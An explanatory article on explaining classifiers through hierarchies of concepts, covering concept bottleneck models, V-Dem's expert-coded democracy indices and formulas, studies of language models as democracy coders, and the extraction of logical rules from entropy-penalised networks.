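# Explaining classifiers through hierarchies of intermediate concepts

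## What it means to explain a decision by levels of concepts

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gave the answer it did. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as an X-ray, a photograph or a row of figures about a country, to one or more categories from a fixed list. Neural networks make good classifiers, but their decisions are hard to understand because they depend on a great many numerical weights, none of which has a name. In one family of methods, the model first computes properties that people have names for, which researchers call concepts, and uses them to choose the category. Some of these models arrange their concepts in levels, computing low-level concepts first, then broader ones from those, and finally the category.

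### From input scores to concepts

In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to decide whether a country is an electoral democracy. They used V-Dem, a dataset in which country experts score political regimes year by year. For each country and year, the network receives 483 indicators on matters such as media bias, party bans and the independence of high courts. Someone might ask why the network classified a particular country as an electoral democracy.

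The usual explanation of a decision gives each input a score. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes two popular tools for producing such scores. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near a single case and uses that model's weights as the scores. SHAP removes inputs and measures how the output changes. Either would return 483 numbers here. Barbiero and colleagues object that such scores cannot show how a network combines its inputs, and a small example supports them. Suppose a verdict depends on two yes-or-no inputs, and we compare a case where both are yes with one where both are no. SHAP credits each input with one half, whether the verdict requires both to be yes or either one would be enough.

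Images add a further difficulty, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) also report that some scoring methods are unreliable. Certain explanations may stay the same after the network's weights are reset at random, so they can hardly describe what the network learned. In their view, more reliable methods would still leave the main problem, which is that a highlighted patch of an image does not tell a non-expert what the network recognised in it. This problem matters less for the democracy data, where every indicator already has a name. There the difficulty is mostly that the list of indicators is long and the explanation doesn't show how they combine.

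One rule that Barbiero and colleagues extracted from their network classifies a country as an electoral democracy exactly when its elections are free and fair, it elects its officials, and its civil society takes part in politics. Each condition is one of 82 mid-level indices between the indicators and the classification. A reader who doubts the classification can point to the condition that looks wrong.

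### Concept bottleneck models

Poeta and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "concept": attributes that humans define, clusters that a network forms by itself, typical training examples, and phrases from textual descriptions of the classes. Human-defined attributes are central to explaining a decision in ordinary words. Each is a property with a name people understand, such as "free elections" or "hooked bill", that a model predicts or takes as input.

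Adding concepts splits the classifier into two functions. The function g maps an input x, such as the pixels of a knee X-ray, to k numbers, one per concept. Then f maps those numbers to the decision, so the prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)). Since f never receives x itself, x can affect the prediction only through the k concept values. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named this kind of classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers had already applied the idea to faces and animals by 2009, but networks that mapped inputs directly to answers soon became more accurate.

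Koh and colleagues started from an ordinary neural network, whose intermediate layers consist of units with no agreed meaning. They resized one of those layers to k units and added a penalty for each unit that disagreed with the human label for its concept. Training therefore needs three things for every case: the input x, the true concept values c and the true answer y. They compared three ways of using them. In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts from x, while f separately learns to predict y from the true concepts. In sequential training, g comes first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising, over all training cases,

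L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y measures the error in the decision, Lⱼ measures the error in concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 the concept labels drop out and an ordinary network remains.

Their medical test used about 36,000 knee X-rays and ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the root mean square error was 0.44 for the ordinary network and between 0.42 and 0.44 for the three bottleneck versions, so predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy, at least on this task.

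It also made possible an intervention, in which a person corrects a predicted concept by hand and f recomputes the decision. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can change that value and read off the new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the recorded true values, and correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This works only if the unit labelled "bone spur" really tracks bone spurs. In a joint model with λ as low as 0.01, substituting the true values slightly increased the error. *What's in the Bottle?*, a recent survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), describes the intermediate concepts as "ideally human-understandable", and "ideally" is warranted because a unit may not track the concept it is named after.

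An intervention changes only a number in the model, not the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the swelling value may well improve the model's prediction, but that is no evidence that reducing the swelling would help the patient.

### Adding a second level

The arrangement can have more than one layer of concepts. In the democracy classifier, a function f₁ maps the 483 indicators to the 82 indices, and a function f₂ maps the indices to the verdict. If c₁ is the list of indicator values, the prediction of this two-stage concept classifier is ŷ = f₂(f₁(c₁)). The classifier does not need g, because the indicators are already concepts and only have to be rescaled to numbers between 0 and 1. An image classifier with two levels of concepts would apply g first.

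Ciravegna and colleagues call this design "cascading". They present it as attractive because each stage can be explained in terms of its own inputs and people can intervene at more than one level. Correcting an indicator, such as the one for party bans, can change every index that f₁ computes from it, and through them the verdict. Correcting an index can change the verdict directly but leaves the indicators as they were, so the index may no longer agree with them. Adding the second level requires a second set of labels if the middle layer is to match indices that people recognise.

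### Three relations called a hierarchy

Papers on this subject use the word "hierarchy" for at least three different relations, and each supports different inferences.

V-Dem's indices are an example of composition, in which the higher concept is a score built from lower ones. Media bias is one of the indicators used to measure freedom of expression. A country with rather biased media can still do fairly well on freedom of expression if its scores on the other indicators are good.

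Generality is a stricter relation between levels than composition. An apple is a kind of fruit, so a picture that contains an apple contains fruit. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, build on this relation. In one of their examples, an image can contain onions only if it contains vegetables. If a model gives an apple a probability of 0.9 and fruit a probability of 0.2, we can tell that it has made an error without looking at the picture. There is no such simple test for a composed index. Hill and colleagues also allow sub-concepts that can be present only when the parent concept is absent. This stretches the everyday idea of generality, since a thing found only in pictures without fruit is not a kind of fruit.

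A tree over the classes organises the possible answers. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) build such trees for images and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. The root might separate animals from vehicles, and a lower branching point cats from dogs. Apart from a calibration factor, the probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities along its path. For example, if "animal" has probability 0.9 and "cat, given animal" has probability 0.8, the result is 0.72. Wang and Paschke use the tree mainly to keep irrelevant concepts out. They observe that a model with all its concepts in a single layer may use "doors" or "body paint" to recognise cats, because of accidental correlations in the data. A tree can exclude vehicle concepts from the choice between cat and dog. However, "animal" is an intermediate answer in such a tree, and the reasons for taking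 each branch are still the concepts at the branching point.

### Built in or fitted afterwards

A concept bottleneck model has its concepts built in. Post-hoc explanation instead looks for concepts in a classifier that has already been trained without them. One method is the linear probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the network's internal values. Koh and colleagues fitted probes to their ordinary X-ray network and got a typical concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even if a probe could accurately detect "narrow joint space" in the network's internal values, there would be no clear way to change that concept alone and see whether the grade changes.

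Another method leaves the original network's internal values unchanged. Ciravegna and colleagues train a second, more readable network to imitate the original's answers, then explain the second network. This preserves the original's accuracy, but the explanation holds for the original only as far as the second network imitates it correctly.

Concepts explain a classifier's decision only if the decision passes through them, regardless of when they were added to the network. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a way to convert one layer of a trained network into a concept bottleneck using a small set of labelled examples. Although the concepts are added after training, the converted classifier does use them to decide. By contrast, Koh and colleagues discuss networks that are trained with concepts from the start but predict the concepts and the answer side by side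 from shared internal values. Such a network can output a plausible list of concepts next to its answer, but editing the list has no effect on the answer.

### What to ask of each case

It helps to know who supplied the hierarchy. V-Dem's indicators and indices existed before Barbiero and colleagues trained a classifier on them. Wang and Paschke build their tree by clustering numerical summaries of images, then use a language model to name the branching points. Hill and colleagues use an algorithm to find sub-concepts inside a trained network, and people can name these by looking at the images that activate them most strongly. A name given to a group after it has been formed is a hypothesis about what the group represents, and it needs to be tested separately.

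Levels can also differ in whether they were supervised, that is, whether the training data contained true values for them. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, evaluates supervised and unsupervised models by different criteria, because without labels there is no true value to compare a predicted concept with. Evaluators must then rely on indirect signs, such as whether the image regions behind a concept resemble one another across pictures.

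Explanations also differ in whether they cover a single case or a whole class. In a model with levels, an explanation may cover only one step. The democracy rule quoted above explains only f₂, the step from the indices to the verdict, and not how the 483 indicators led to the indices.

Most studies check the explanation by reporting how accurately the model predicts the answer and the concepts. Alshami and colleagues show that these two measures are not enough. Among the supervised models they tested, high accuracy on both could coexist with leakage, where predicted concepts carry information about the answer that the true concepts lack, and with weak grounding, where a model may correctly predict "hooked bill" from something other than the bill. To detect weak grounding, they measure what share of the evidence for a concept falls inside the region that annotators marked for it.

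Few studies have tested whether concepts help the people who are supposed to use them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with a total of 705 participants. In one, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. Help from the model raised their accuracy from 76% to between 81% and 83%, and whether they saw the model's concepts or only its answer made no reliable difference overall. In the other, people told two species of sparrow apart. They scored 73% unaided, 79% with the model's answer alone, 82% when they also saw its six concepts, and 83% when they could also correct the concepts. Only the last two scores were reliably higher than the unaided score, and neither was reliably higher than the score with the answer alone.

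About a third of the participants who could correct the concepts never did so. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy in the sparrow experiment to 86%, which did exceed the accuracy of participants shown the answer alone. The remaining participants may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole gain, since the same exclusion made no difference in the email experiment. The concepts there, such as "time pressure", were more a matter of opinion than the stripes on a sparrow's chest.

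## How V-Dem turns expert answers into a hierarchy of democracy scores

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project at the University of Gothenburg that measures how democratic countries are, and in which respects. According to Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*, the March 2026 release covers 202 countries and goes back as far as 1789.

Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, describe the levels of the dataset. The lowest level has 531 indicators. The next has 93 indices for narrower concepts, such as clean elections or corruption, and the one above that has five broad components. The top level has five indices for different ideals of democracy: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian. The team also wanted to score majoritarian and consensual democracy but found no defensible way to measure either in full.

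### Who codes what

V-Dem's staff and research assistants code matters of fact, such as the share of adults who may legally vote, from existing sources. Country experts answer questions that call for judgement, such as how far journalists censor themselves. V-Dem computes its indices from these two kinds of variable, and also imports some variables, such as GDP, from other sources. V-Dem's 2025 codebook lists 820 variables, of which 228 are factual, 321 expert-coded, 163 indices and 57 imported. The other 51 come from a questionnaire about the experts. Where V-Dem has measures of both the law and actual practice, its indices rely mainly on practice, which gives the experts a large role.

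About 85% of the experts are academics, and the rest include editors, analysts and judges. V-Dem aims for at least three of every five to be nationals or permanent residents of the country they rate, and it excludes anyone with close ties to a political party or senior officials. Each expert answers only the surveys on topics they know about, such as the media or the judiciary. V-Dem aims for five experts for every question, country and year, and the 2026 release averaged 5.1 per country and survey. More than 5,000 experts have taken part since 2012. They work separately, and V-Dem keeps secret the names of those who rate the period since 1900, partly because taking part could endanger them in repressive states.

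For the years before 1900, one or two historical specialists answer all the questions for a country. For recent years, V-Dem sometimes has fewer experts than it aims for, and it warns in its codebook that a score can then change markedly when an expert leaves, even if nothing has changed in the country. It advises users to drop any score based on three or fewer ratings.

### From several answers to one score

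Most expert questions offer a short list of ordered answers. For example, one asks whether an election was free of violence between civilians, with answers from 0, for widespread violence with many deaths or refugees, to 4, for a peaceful election. A simple average of five such answers would be misleading because experts differ in where they draw the lines between answers. As Coppedge and colleagues put it, "one coder's somewhat may be another coder's not really". The step from 0 to 1 also need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

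V-Dem therefore uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for scoring tests. It assumes that each country has a true position z on a continuous scale, here from endemic violence to none, which experts perceive with some error. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that expert r gives an answer above level k is

P(answer above k) = Φ(βᵣ(z − τᵣₖ)),

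where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, τᵣₖ is the point on the scale at which this expert moves from level k to the next, and βᵣ is the expert's reliability.

Suppose z is 0.5, and two experts with β = 1 are choosing between levels 2 and 3. A lenient expert with a threshold of 0.2 answers 3 or higher with probability Φ(0.3), or 62%. For a stricter expert with a threshold of 0.8, the probability is 38%. They will often disagree even though they perceive the country equally well. If both have a β of 3, the probabilities become 82% and 18%, because more reliable experts apply their own standards more consistently.

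The model estimates z, the thresholds and the reliabilities together from the pattern of agreement among experts. If an expert usually answers a level below everyone else, the model estimates high thresholds for that expert and corrects for them. If an expert's answers bear little relation to the other experts' answers, it estimates a low reliability and gives those answers less weight. It also uses the experts' ratings of their own confidence, from 1 to 100. The result is a probability distribution for z for each country and year. V-Dem publishes the median as the score, with an interval containing 68% of the probability. The interval is wider when experts disagree or there are few of them.

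Comparing countries is harder, because the people who rate Denmark seldom rate Rwanda. If Danish experts were stricter than Rwandan ones, we could not tell from their ratings of the two countries alone. V-Dem has asked some experts to rate more than one country over the full period, and 600 to 700 have done so. Since 2015 it has also asked experts to rate short descriptions of fictional countries. These require no local knowledge, so differences in the ratings show differences in standards. The model also treats a run of years in which no expert changes a rating as a single year, which gives more weight to the experts who link countries. Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that having the same experts rate several countries would not by itself make scores fully comparable. The model also has to assume that experts' thresholds are not too far apart.

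The scores typically lie between −5 and 5, with 0 near the average for all countries and years. V-Dem also converts them back to the original answer scale so readers can compare them with the wording of the questions. If the model gives a country a 90% chance of level 4 and a 10% chance of level 3, the converted score is 3.9. The converted scores are easier to read but distort distances, since half a point near the middle of the scale may not represent the same change as half a point near the end.

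### From media bias to freedom of expression

Media bias is one of eight indicators behind V-Dem's index of freedom of expression. The others cover censorship, harassment of journalists, self-censorship, media criticism of the government, the range of views in the media, private and public discussion, and academic and cultural expression. V-Dem combines them by factor analysis, which estimates a single underlying quantity from how the indicators vary together. It repeats the analysis 600 times, with different plausible values for the indicators each time, so that the index reflects uncertainty about them. Finally, it converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

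For most indicators combined in this way, V-Dem (2026) publishes a "uniqueness" score, the share of the indicator's variation that the common factor leaves unexplained. For media bias it is 0.313, so the factor explains roughly 69% of the variation. Among the indicators of clean elections, violence between civilians has a higher uniqueness of 0.640, so a country can do well on that index despite a violent campaign. Among the indicators of freedom of association, the autonomy of opposition parties has a uniqueness of only 0.023, so that index is nearly the same as this one indicator.

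Many indicators count towards several indices, so the structure is not a strict tree. The indicator for party bans, for example, counts towards freedom of association, political civil liberties and two indices of accountability.

Freedom of expression is one of five components of the electoral democracy index:

| Component | Main contents | How V-Dem computes it | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
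| Freedom of expression | Censorship, media bias, harassment of journalists, open discussion | Factor analysis of expert-coded indicators | 1/4 |
| Freedom of association | Party bans, opposition autonomy, multiparty elections, freedom of civil society groups | Factor analysis of expert-coded indicators | 1/4 |
| Clean elections | Independent election authority, accurate voter roll, vote buying, intimidation, violence | Factor analysis of expert-coded indicators; 0 if there is no electoral regime | 1/4 |
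| Suffrage | Share of adult citizens with the legal right to vote | Percentage divided by 100 | 1/8 |
| Elected officials | Whether the chief executive and legislature owe their posts to elections | Formula that traces who appoints whom | 1/8 |

Two of these scores measure less than their names suggest. Suffrage, for example, covers only the legal right to vote. A country where every adult has that right scores 1 even if officials keep some away from the polls, and a country where only men have it scores 0.5.

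The elected officials index is narrower still, since it counts sham elections too. A country scores 1 if a fully elected parliament chooses its prime minister, even if the votes were counted dishonestly. It scores 0.5 if a directly elected president heads the government but the whole legislature is appointed. According to the codebook, the index is useful mainly for building other indices and should not be read as an important element of democracy in its own right. If a classifier's rule includes the condition that a country "elects its officials", that condition does not imply that the vote was honest, which the clean elections index measures.

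### The electoral democracy index

Let X stand for expression, A for association, C for clean elections, S for suffrage and E for elected officials. The formula in the current release is

electoral democracy = ½ (X · A · C · S · E) + ½ (X/4 + A/4 + C/4 + S/8 + E/8).

The two halves reflect different views of what a concept is. In one view, which Coppedge and colleagues trace to the political scientist Giovanni Sartori, every defining feature is necessary. Votes for all mean little if the opposition cannot run for office, and multiplication captures this because one low value pulls down the whole product. In the other view, which addition captures, strength in one feature can partly make up for weakness in another. Swiss women could not vote in national elections before 1971, but Switzerland was more democratic than Mussolini's Italy because people excluded from voting could organise, protest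 and read independent newspapers. V-Dem's team had no strong reason to prefer either view, so it gave them equal weight. Within the sum, suffrage and elected officials each count half as much as the other features because a country can score highly on them by meeting formal requirements.

If all five components are 0.8, their product is 0.8⁵, or 0.328, and their weighted sum is 0.8. The index is the average of the two, 0.564. If clean elections then falls to 0.2 while the others stay at 0.8, the product drops to 0.082 and the sum to 0.65, so the index is 0.366. The change in this one component moves the country from just above 0.5 to well below it, and Coppedge and colleagues describe 0.5 as the level above which observers tend to regard a country as an electoral democracy in a minimal sense.

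In a more repressive country, where the other four components were 0.4, the same fall would lower the index by only 0.08, compared with 0.20 in the example above. The effect of a small change in clean elections is the size of that change multiplied by 1/8 + ½ (X · A · S · E). This multiplier depends on all the other components, so no fixed importance score for clean elections could describe both countries. Under this formula, a country with a zero on any component cannot exceed 0.44, whatever its other scores.

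The level above repeats the pattern. The liberal democracy index combines electoral democracy, P, with a liberal component, L, which averages equality before the law, judicial constraints on the executive and legislative constraints on it:

liberal democracy = ¼ P^1.585 + ¼ L + ½ P^1.585 · L.

V-Dem's team chose the exponent so that a country with P = 0.5 and a perfect liberal component scores exactly 0.5. If the liberal component L is 0.8, the fall in clean elections in the example above would lower the liberal democracy score from 0.46 to 0.33. At these upper levels, V-Dem applies each formula to 900 plausible values of every component that has an uncertainty estimate, and again reports a median and an interval.

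Other formulas would rank countries in much the same way. Coppedge and colleagues compared the official formula with a pure product, a pure sum and several other weightings, and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. The average score differs more between formulas. A country with 0.8 on every component would score 0.33 under the pure product and 0.80 under the pure sum, so whether a country scores above or below 0.5 can still depend on the formula.

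### Regime categories

V-Dem's Regimes of the World scheme classifies countries as closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies or liberal democracies. According to Our World in Data, a country is a closed autocracy if either its legislature or its chief executive did not come to office through multiparty elections. It is an electoral autocracy if both did, but the elections were not meaningful, free and fair. If the elections were meaningful, free and fair, the country is a democracy, and it counts as a liberal democracy if it also meets further conditions. According to V-Dem's list of inputs, these conditions draw on access to justice for men and for women, transparent laws, and the liberal component.

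The inputs also include the electoral democracy index and expert answers on whether elections were multiparty and free and fair. Some indicators therefore affect the category twice, once directly and once through the index. Categories also discard information about how much scores differ, because countries with very different scores can share a label and two with almost identical scores can get different labels if a boundary falls between them.

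### Do the experts' standards drift?

V-Dem's scores depend on experts applying stable standards. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) summarises a 2024 dispute about this in the journal *Political Science & Politics*. Little and Meng, and separately Treisman, argued that psychological biases could skew expert ratings. The worldwide decline of democracy in V-Dem's scores might then partly reflect these biases, since more factual observations of institutions do not support it. Knutsen, one of V-Dem's investigators, and colleagues published a critique of the argument.

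V-Dem has several safeguards for its expert ratings. Experts complete a questionnaire about their background and their views on democracy. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether any of these answers predict the ratings and found that only country of origin did so consistently, with domestic experts judging more harshly. Many newly recruited experts also rate a few widely spaced years, such as 1900, 1925 and 1950, which helps the model align their standards with those of earlier raters. Each year an algorithm compares every expert's answers with their own earlier answers and with those of colleagues, and flags suspicious patterns, including sudden jumps across many questions in the latest years. Over ten years V-Dem has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen experts.

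These checks are good at finding individual experts who are out of line but much weaker against a change that affects everyone. If most experts became more pessimistic after 2016, for example, they would still agree with one another, and a model that learns from disagreement would have little to correct. Comparisons with older measures of regimes do not settle the matter either. The electoral democracy index correlates at 0.85 with Polity and at 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights scores, but correlations over all countries and years mostly reflect large, lasting differences, such as that between Norway and North Korea, and could stay high even if recent scores had drifted. Coppedge and colleagues themselves consider such comparisons of limited use because they doubt the validity of the older measures.

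A more direct test would be to have experts rate the same fictional country in different years. Its description does not change, so a steady fall in the ratings would suggest that the raters had changed how they rate.

The dispute matters most for claims about recent trends. But a shared bias would also affect both the indicators and the regime categories, so a classifier trained on V-Dem could predict those categories very accurately, and its explanations could be faithful to V-Dem's data, while both were somewhat wrong about the countries.

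### Language models as coders

If human judgement is the weak point, a language model might serve as a second opinion. Weidmann and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B the wording of V-Dem's questions and answer scales for 54 expert-coded indicators in 171 countries. They chose 2023 because V-Dem released that year's scores after both models' training data ended. The prompts named the country and year but included no examples or documents. Of the 9,234 questions, GPT-4o left 5 unanswered and Llama left 45.

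For each country, Weidmann and colleagues correlated a model's answers with V-Dem's scores. The average correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. Judged against the experts, the models also erred in consistent directions. GPT-4o gave lower ratings than the experts in about 80% of countries, and its ratings averaged 0.28 points lower across all countries. Llama gave higher ratings than the experts in 97% of countries, with an average gap of 0.5.

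The models' ratings differed most from the experts' where the experts disagreed among themselves. The typical spread of expert ratings was about 0.25 points for Switzerland and Denmark, and about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Both models matched the experts almost perfectly in the easy cases, but differed from them in opposite directions in the difficult ones, where a second opinion would be most valuable. Averaging the two models reduced the mean difference to about 0.1, but only because one happened to be pessimistic and the other optimistic. A researcher who picked two pessimistic models would gain little from averaging them, and would need expert ratings to discover the problem.

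In *JEV versus LLMs* (October 2026), Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the exercise with newer systems. They tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of text, along with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model from OpenAI, and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. They used 53 indicators and scored 9,041 codes. JEV had the highest average correlation with V-Dem, at 0.68. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.63, the same as their recomputed result for GPT-4o, and Qwen reached 0.59. None of the three models tested is among the strongest of 2026, so the results do not show how well the best current systems would do.

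All the models did worse on codes that had changed since the previous year. The newer ones had an additional advantage, because V-Dem's 2023 scores were public before those models were trained. Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that high agreement may partly reflect recall of the scores. Even GPT-4o and Llama could have seen the scores for earlier years, and a model that repeated an old score would be right wherever the code had not changed. Recall could therefore explain the weaker results on changed codes, but countries in transition are also harder to judge.

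The replication also left out indicators that V-Dem codes only in election years, which make up most of the clean elections component. Neither study can show whether the experts are biased, because both use the experts' scores as the benchmark.

### Checking an explanation against V-Dem's formulas

V-Dem's levels predate the classifiers trained on them, and their documentation is useful for testing explanations. Each indicator has a written question and answer scale, and each index has a published method of calculation. V-Dem's *Download the data* also makes the individual expert ratings public for 273 indicators, so readers can trace a score back to the answers behind it.

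The formulas also let researchers check how a classifier responds when someone corrects a concept. In the example above, lowering clean elections from 0.8 to 0.2 should move a country below the 0.5 level. If a classifier is trained to recognise countries above that level and given all five components, but its classification stays the same, it has not learned the formula. Researchers need to use the formula from the release that supplied the training data, since the first five releases calculated electoral democracy differently.

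Accuracy alone is a weak test here. The regime categories come from the same indicators and indices that the classifier receives, so a highly accurate classifier may only have learned V-Dem's arithmetic. It may not have learned even all of that, because most of the components are strongly correlated and a rule that omits one of them can still classify nearly every country correctly. A rule that ignores suffrage would also give the right answer for a country where only men can vote and every other component is perfect, since the electoral democracy index would still be 0.72. The informative cases are the unusual ones where one component is low and the others are high.

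## How a network over concepts is made to yield logical rules

V-Dem publishes the formulas behind its indices, but a neural network trained on V-Dem's data contains only numerical weights. Researchers have to work out from its behaviour a formula for how it combines concepts. Barbiero and colleagues do this in two stages. During training, a special first layer pushes the network to rely on only a few concepts. After training, they round the concept values and the network's outputs to yes or no, list the combinations that produced a yes, and turn the list into a logical rule.

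### Selecting the relevant concepts

The special layer takes concepts with values between 0 and 1. Each class has its own copy, so the network can use different concepts for different classes. The layer consists of units, and every concept reaches every unit through a weight. For one class, the relevance of concept j is the total size of the weights that leave it:

γⱼ = Σₘ |Wₘⱼ|,

where m runs over the units. If γⱼ is zero, the concept cannot affect the answer. A softmax function then turns these relevances into shares that add up to 1:

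αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ).

Because the total is fixed, one concept's share can grow only if others shrink. The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. At a very high temperature, all concepts get nearly the same share, and at a very low one, the most relevant concept gets almost the whole total.

With hundreds of concepts, many shares would be close to zero. The layer therefore divides each share by the largest one, so that the top concept always scores 1, and multiplies the concept values by these scores:

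sⱼ = αⱼ / max α, and c̃ⱼ = sⱼ · cⱼ.

The rescaled values c̃ then pass through a linear step, h = Wc̃ + b, and the result goes to the rest of the network. If a concept's score is near 0, its rescaled value is also near 0, whatever its original value, so the network learns not to rely on it.

So far nothing forces the scores apart. Barbiero and colleagues add a penalty based on entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread:

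H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ.

The entropy is 0 when one concept has the whole share and reaches its maximum when all concepts have equal shares. The full loss, which training minimises, is

prediction error + λ Σᵢ H(αⁱ),

where i runs over the classes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the entropy alone would leave a single concept per class. But the prediction error rises when the network loses a concept it needs, so training settles on a compromise. In their main experiments, λ ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³.

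### From answers to a rule

Once the network is trained, three thresholds of 0.5 turn its behaviour into logic. A concept enters the explanation if its score sⱼ is at least 0.5. It counts as true if its value cⱼ is at least 0.5, and the network's answer counts as yes if the output is at least 0.5.

For the same weights, a higher temperature τ lets more concepts pass the score threshold and enter the rule. A concept's score equals exp(−(γ_max − γⱼ)/τ), where γⱼ is its relevance and γ_max is the largest relevance, so it passes only if its relevance is within about 0.69τ of γ_max. Barbiero and colleagues used temperatures of 0.7 for some tasks and 5 for others, which gives margins of about 0.5 and 3.5.

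The next step is to build a truth table with one row per case. Each row contains the truth values of the surviving concepts, followed by the network's output. The table is empirical, so common combinations appear many times and others may be missing, whereas a textbook truth table lists every possible combination exactly once.

Every row with a yes becomes a conjunction of concept names joined by "and" (∧), with "not" (¬) in front of the false ones. Each conjunction explains one case. Joining the conjunctions with "or" (∨) gives a rule for the whole class, in disjunctive normal form. Standard algorithms can shorten this rule. For example, (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) reduces to "nose".

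The rule can leave out some rows. Barbiero and colleagues rank the conjunctions by how many cases they cover and add them one at a time until the rule stops becoming more accurate on a separate set of cases. This keeps unusual cases from lengthening the rule. A combination that never occurred, or that the procedure left out, counts as a no unless another part of the rule covers it.

### A worked example

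Suppose two switches control a hall light, which is on when exactly one of them is up. This relation is called exclusive or (XOR). A network receives four concepts: "switch A up", "switch B up", "window open" and "radio on". The window and the radio don't affect the light.

Say that training ends with relevances of 3.0, 2.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and that τ is 1. The shares are then 0.49, 0.44, 0.04 and 0.03, and the scores are 1, 0.90, 0.07 and 0.06. The entropy is 0.94, compared with 1.39 if all four concepts had equal shares and 0.69 if the two switches had half each. Only the switches pass the threshold, so the truth table has two concept columns:

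| Case | Values (A, B, window, radio) | Switch A up | Switch B up | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cases 1 and 2 both give A ∧ ¬B, and case 3 gives ¬A ∧ B. The rule for the class is therefore

light on ↔ (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B),

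where ↔ means "exactly when". This is the correct definition of XOR.

Without the selection step, the same five cases would have produced a longer rule, made of three conjunctions of four conditions each. It would wrongly classify the light as off when A is up, B is down, the window is open and the radio is on, because nobody had recorded that combination.

In the code published with their paper, Barbiero and colleagues set up the same problem with 101 extra inputs. This is an easy test because the extra inputs are always zero, and the network cannot learn a false pattern from an input that never changes.

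### Comparing the entropy penalty with L1

A more common way to simplify a network is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and so pushes small weights towards zero. Barbiero and colleagues compared the two penalties on a toy dataset with eight rows and four yes-or-no inputs. One target, y, was the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and the other, z, was true when x₃ or x₄ was true.

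They trained three networks. The first had an ordinary first layer and an L1 penalty, which removed some connections but left it unclear which inputs mattered for which target. The second combined the entropy layer with an L1 penalty and gave x₃ a score of about 0.99 for y, although x₁ and x₂ completely determine y. The third combined the entropy layer with the entropy penalty. It discarded x₃, and the rules extracted from it matched the true formulas.

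An L1 penalty depends only on the total relevance, so it gives the same penalty to two concepts with relevances of 2 and 2 as to two with 3 and 1. At τ = 1, the entropy is 0.69 for the even pair and 0.37 for the uneven one, so an entropy penalty pushes the network towards dropping a concept. The scores depend only on the gaps between relevances. If an L1 penalty shrinks all the relevances towards zero, the gaps shrink too, and every score moves towards 1.

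The experiment is tiny, however, and x₃ is not quite irrelevant. Barbiero and colleagues describe such inputs as uncorrelated with the target, but in their data x₁ and x₂ are both 0 whenever x₃ is 1, so y is 0 too. Knowing x₃ therefore helps to predict y unless x₁ and x₂ are already known. The result is evidence that the entropy penalty can remove a redundant concept, not that it can remove noise.

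In real data, many concepts overlap. If two concepts carry nearly the same information, the penalty encourages the network to keep only one, and chance may decide which. Barbiero and colleagues measured how often the same concepts reappeared in the rules when they retrained the model on different parts of the data. On hospital records, the rate was 29% for the entropy network and 40% for a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a sequence of questions. A concept's absence from a rule is therefore weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter.

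### Where the rule and the network disagree

A concept with a score of 0.4 is left out of the rule, but it still enters the network at 40% of its value. If it changes the network's answer in some cases, two rows of the truth table can have identical truth values but different answers. The rule gives both rows the same answer, so it will misstate the network's answer for one of them.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rule gives the same answer as the network. The hospital records come from MIMIC-II, a database of intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict who would recover. The rules had a fidelity of 79% on this task, so they disagreed with the network in about one case in five.

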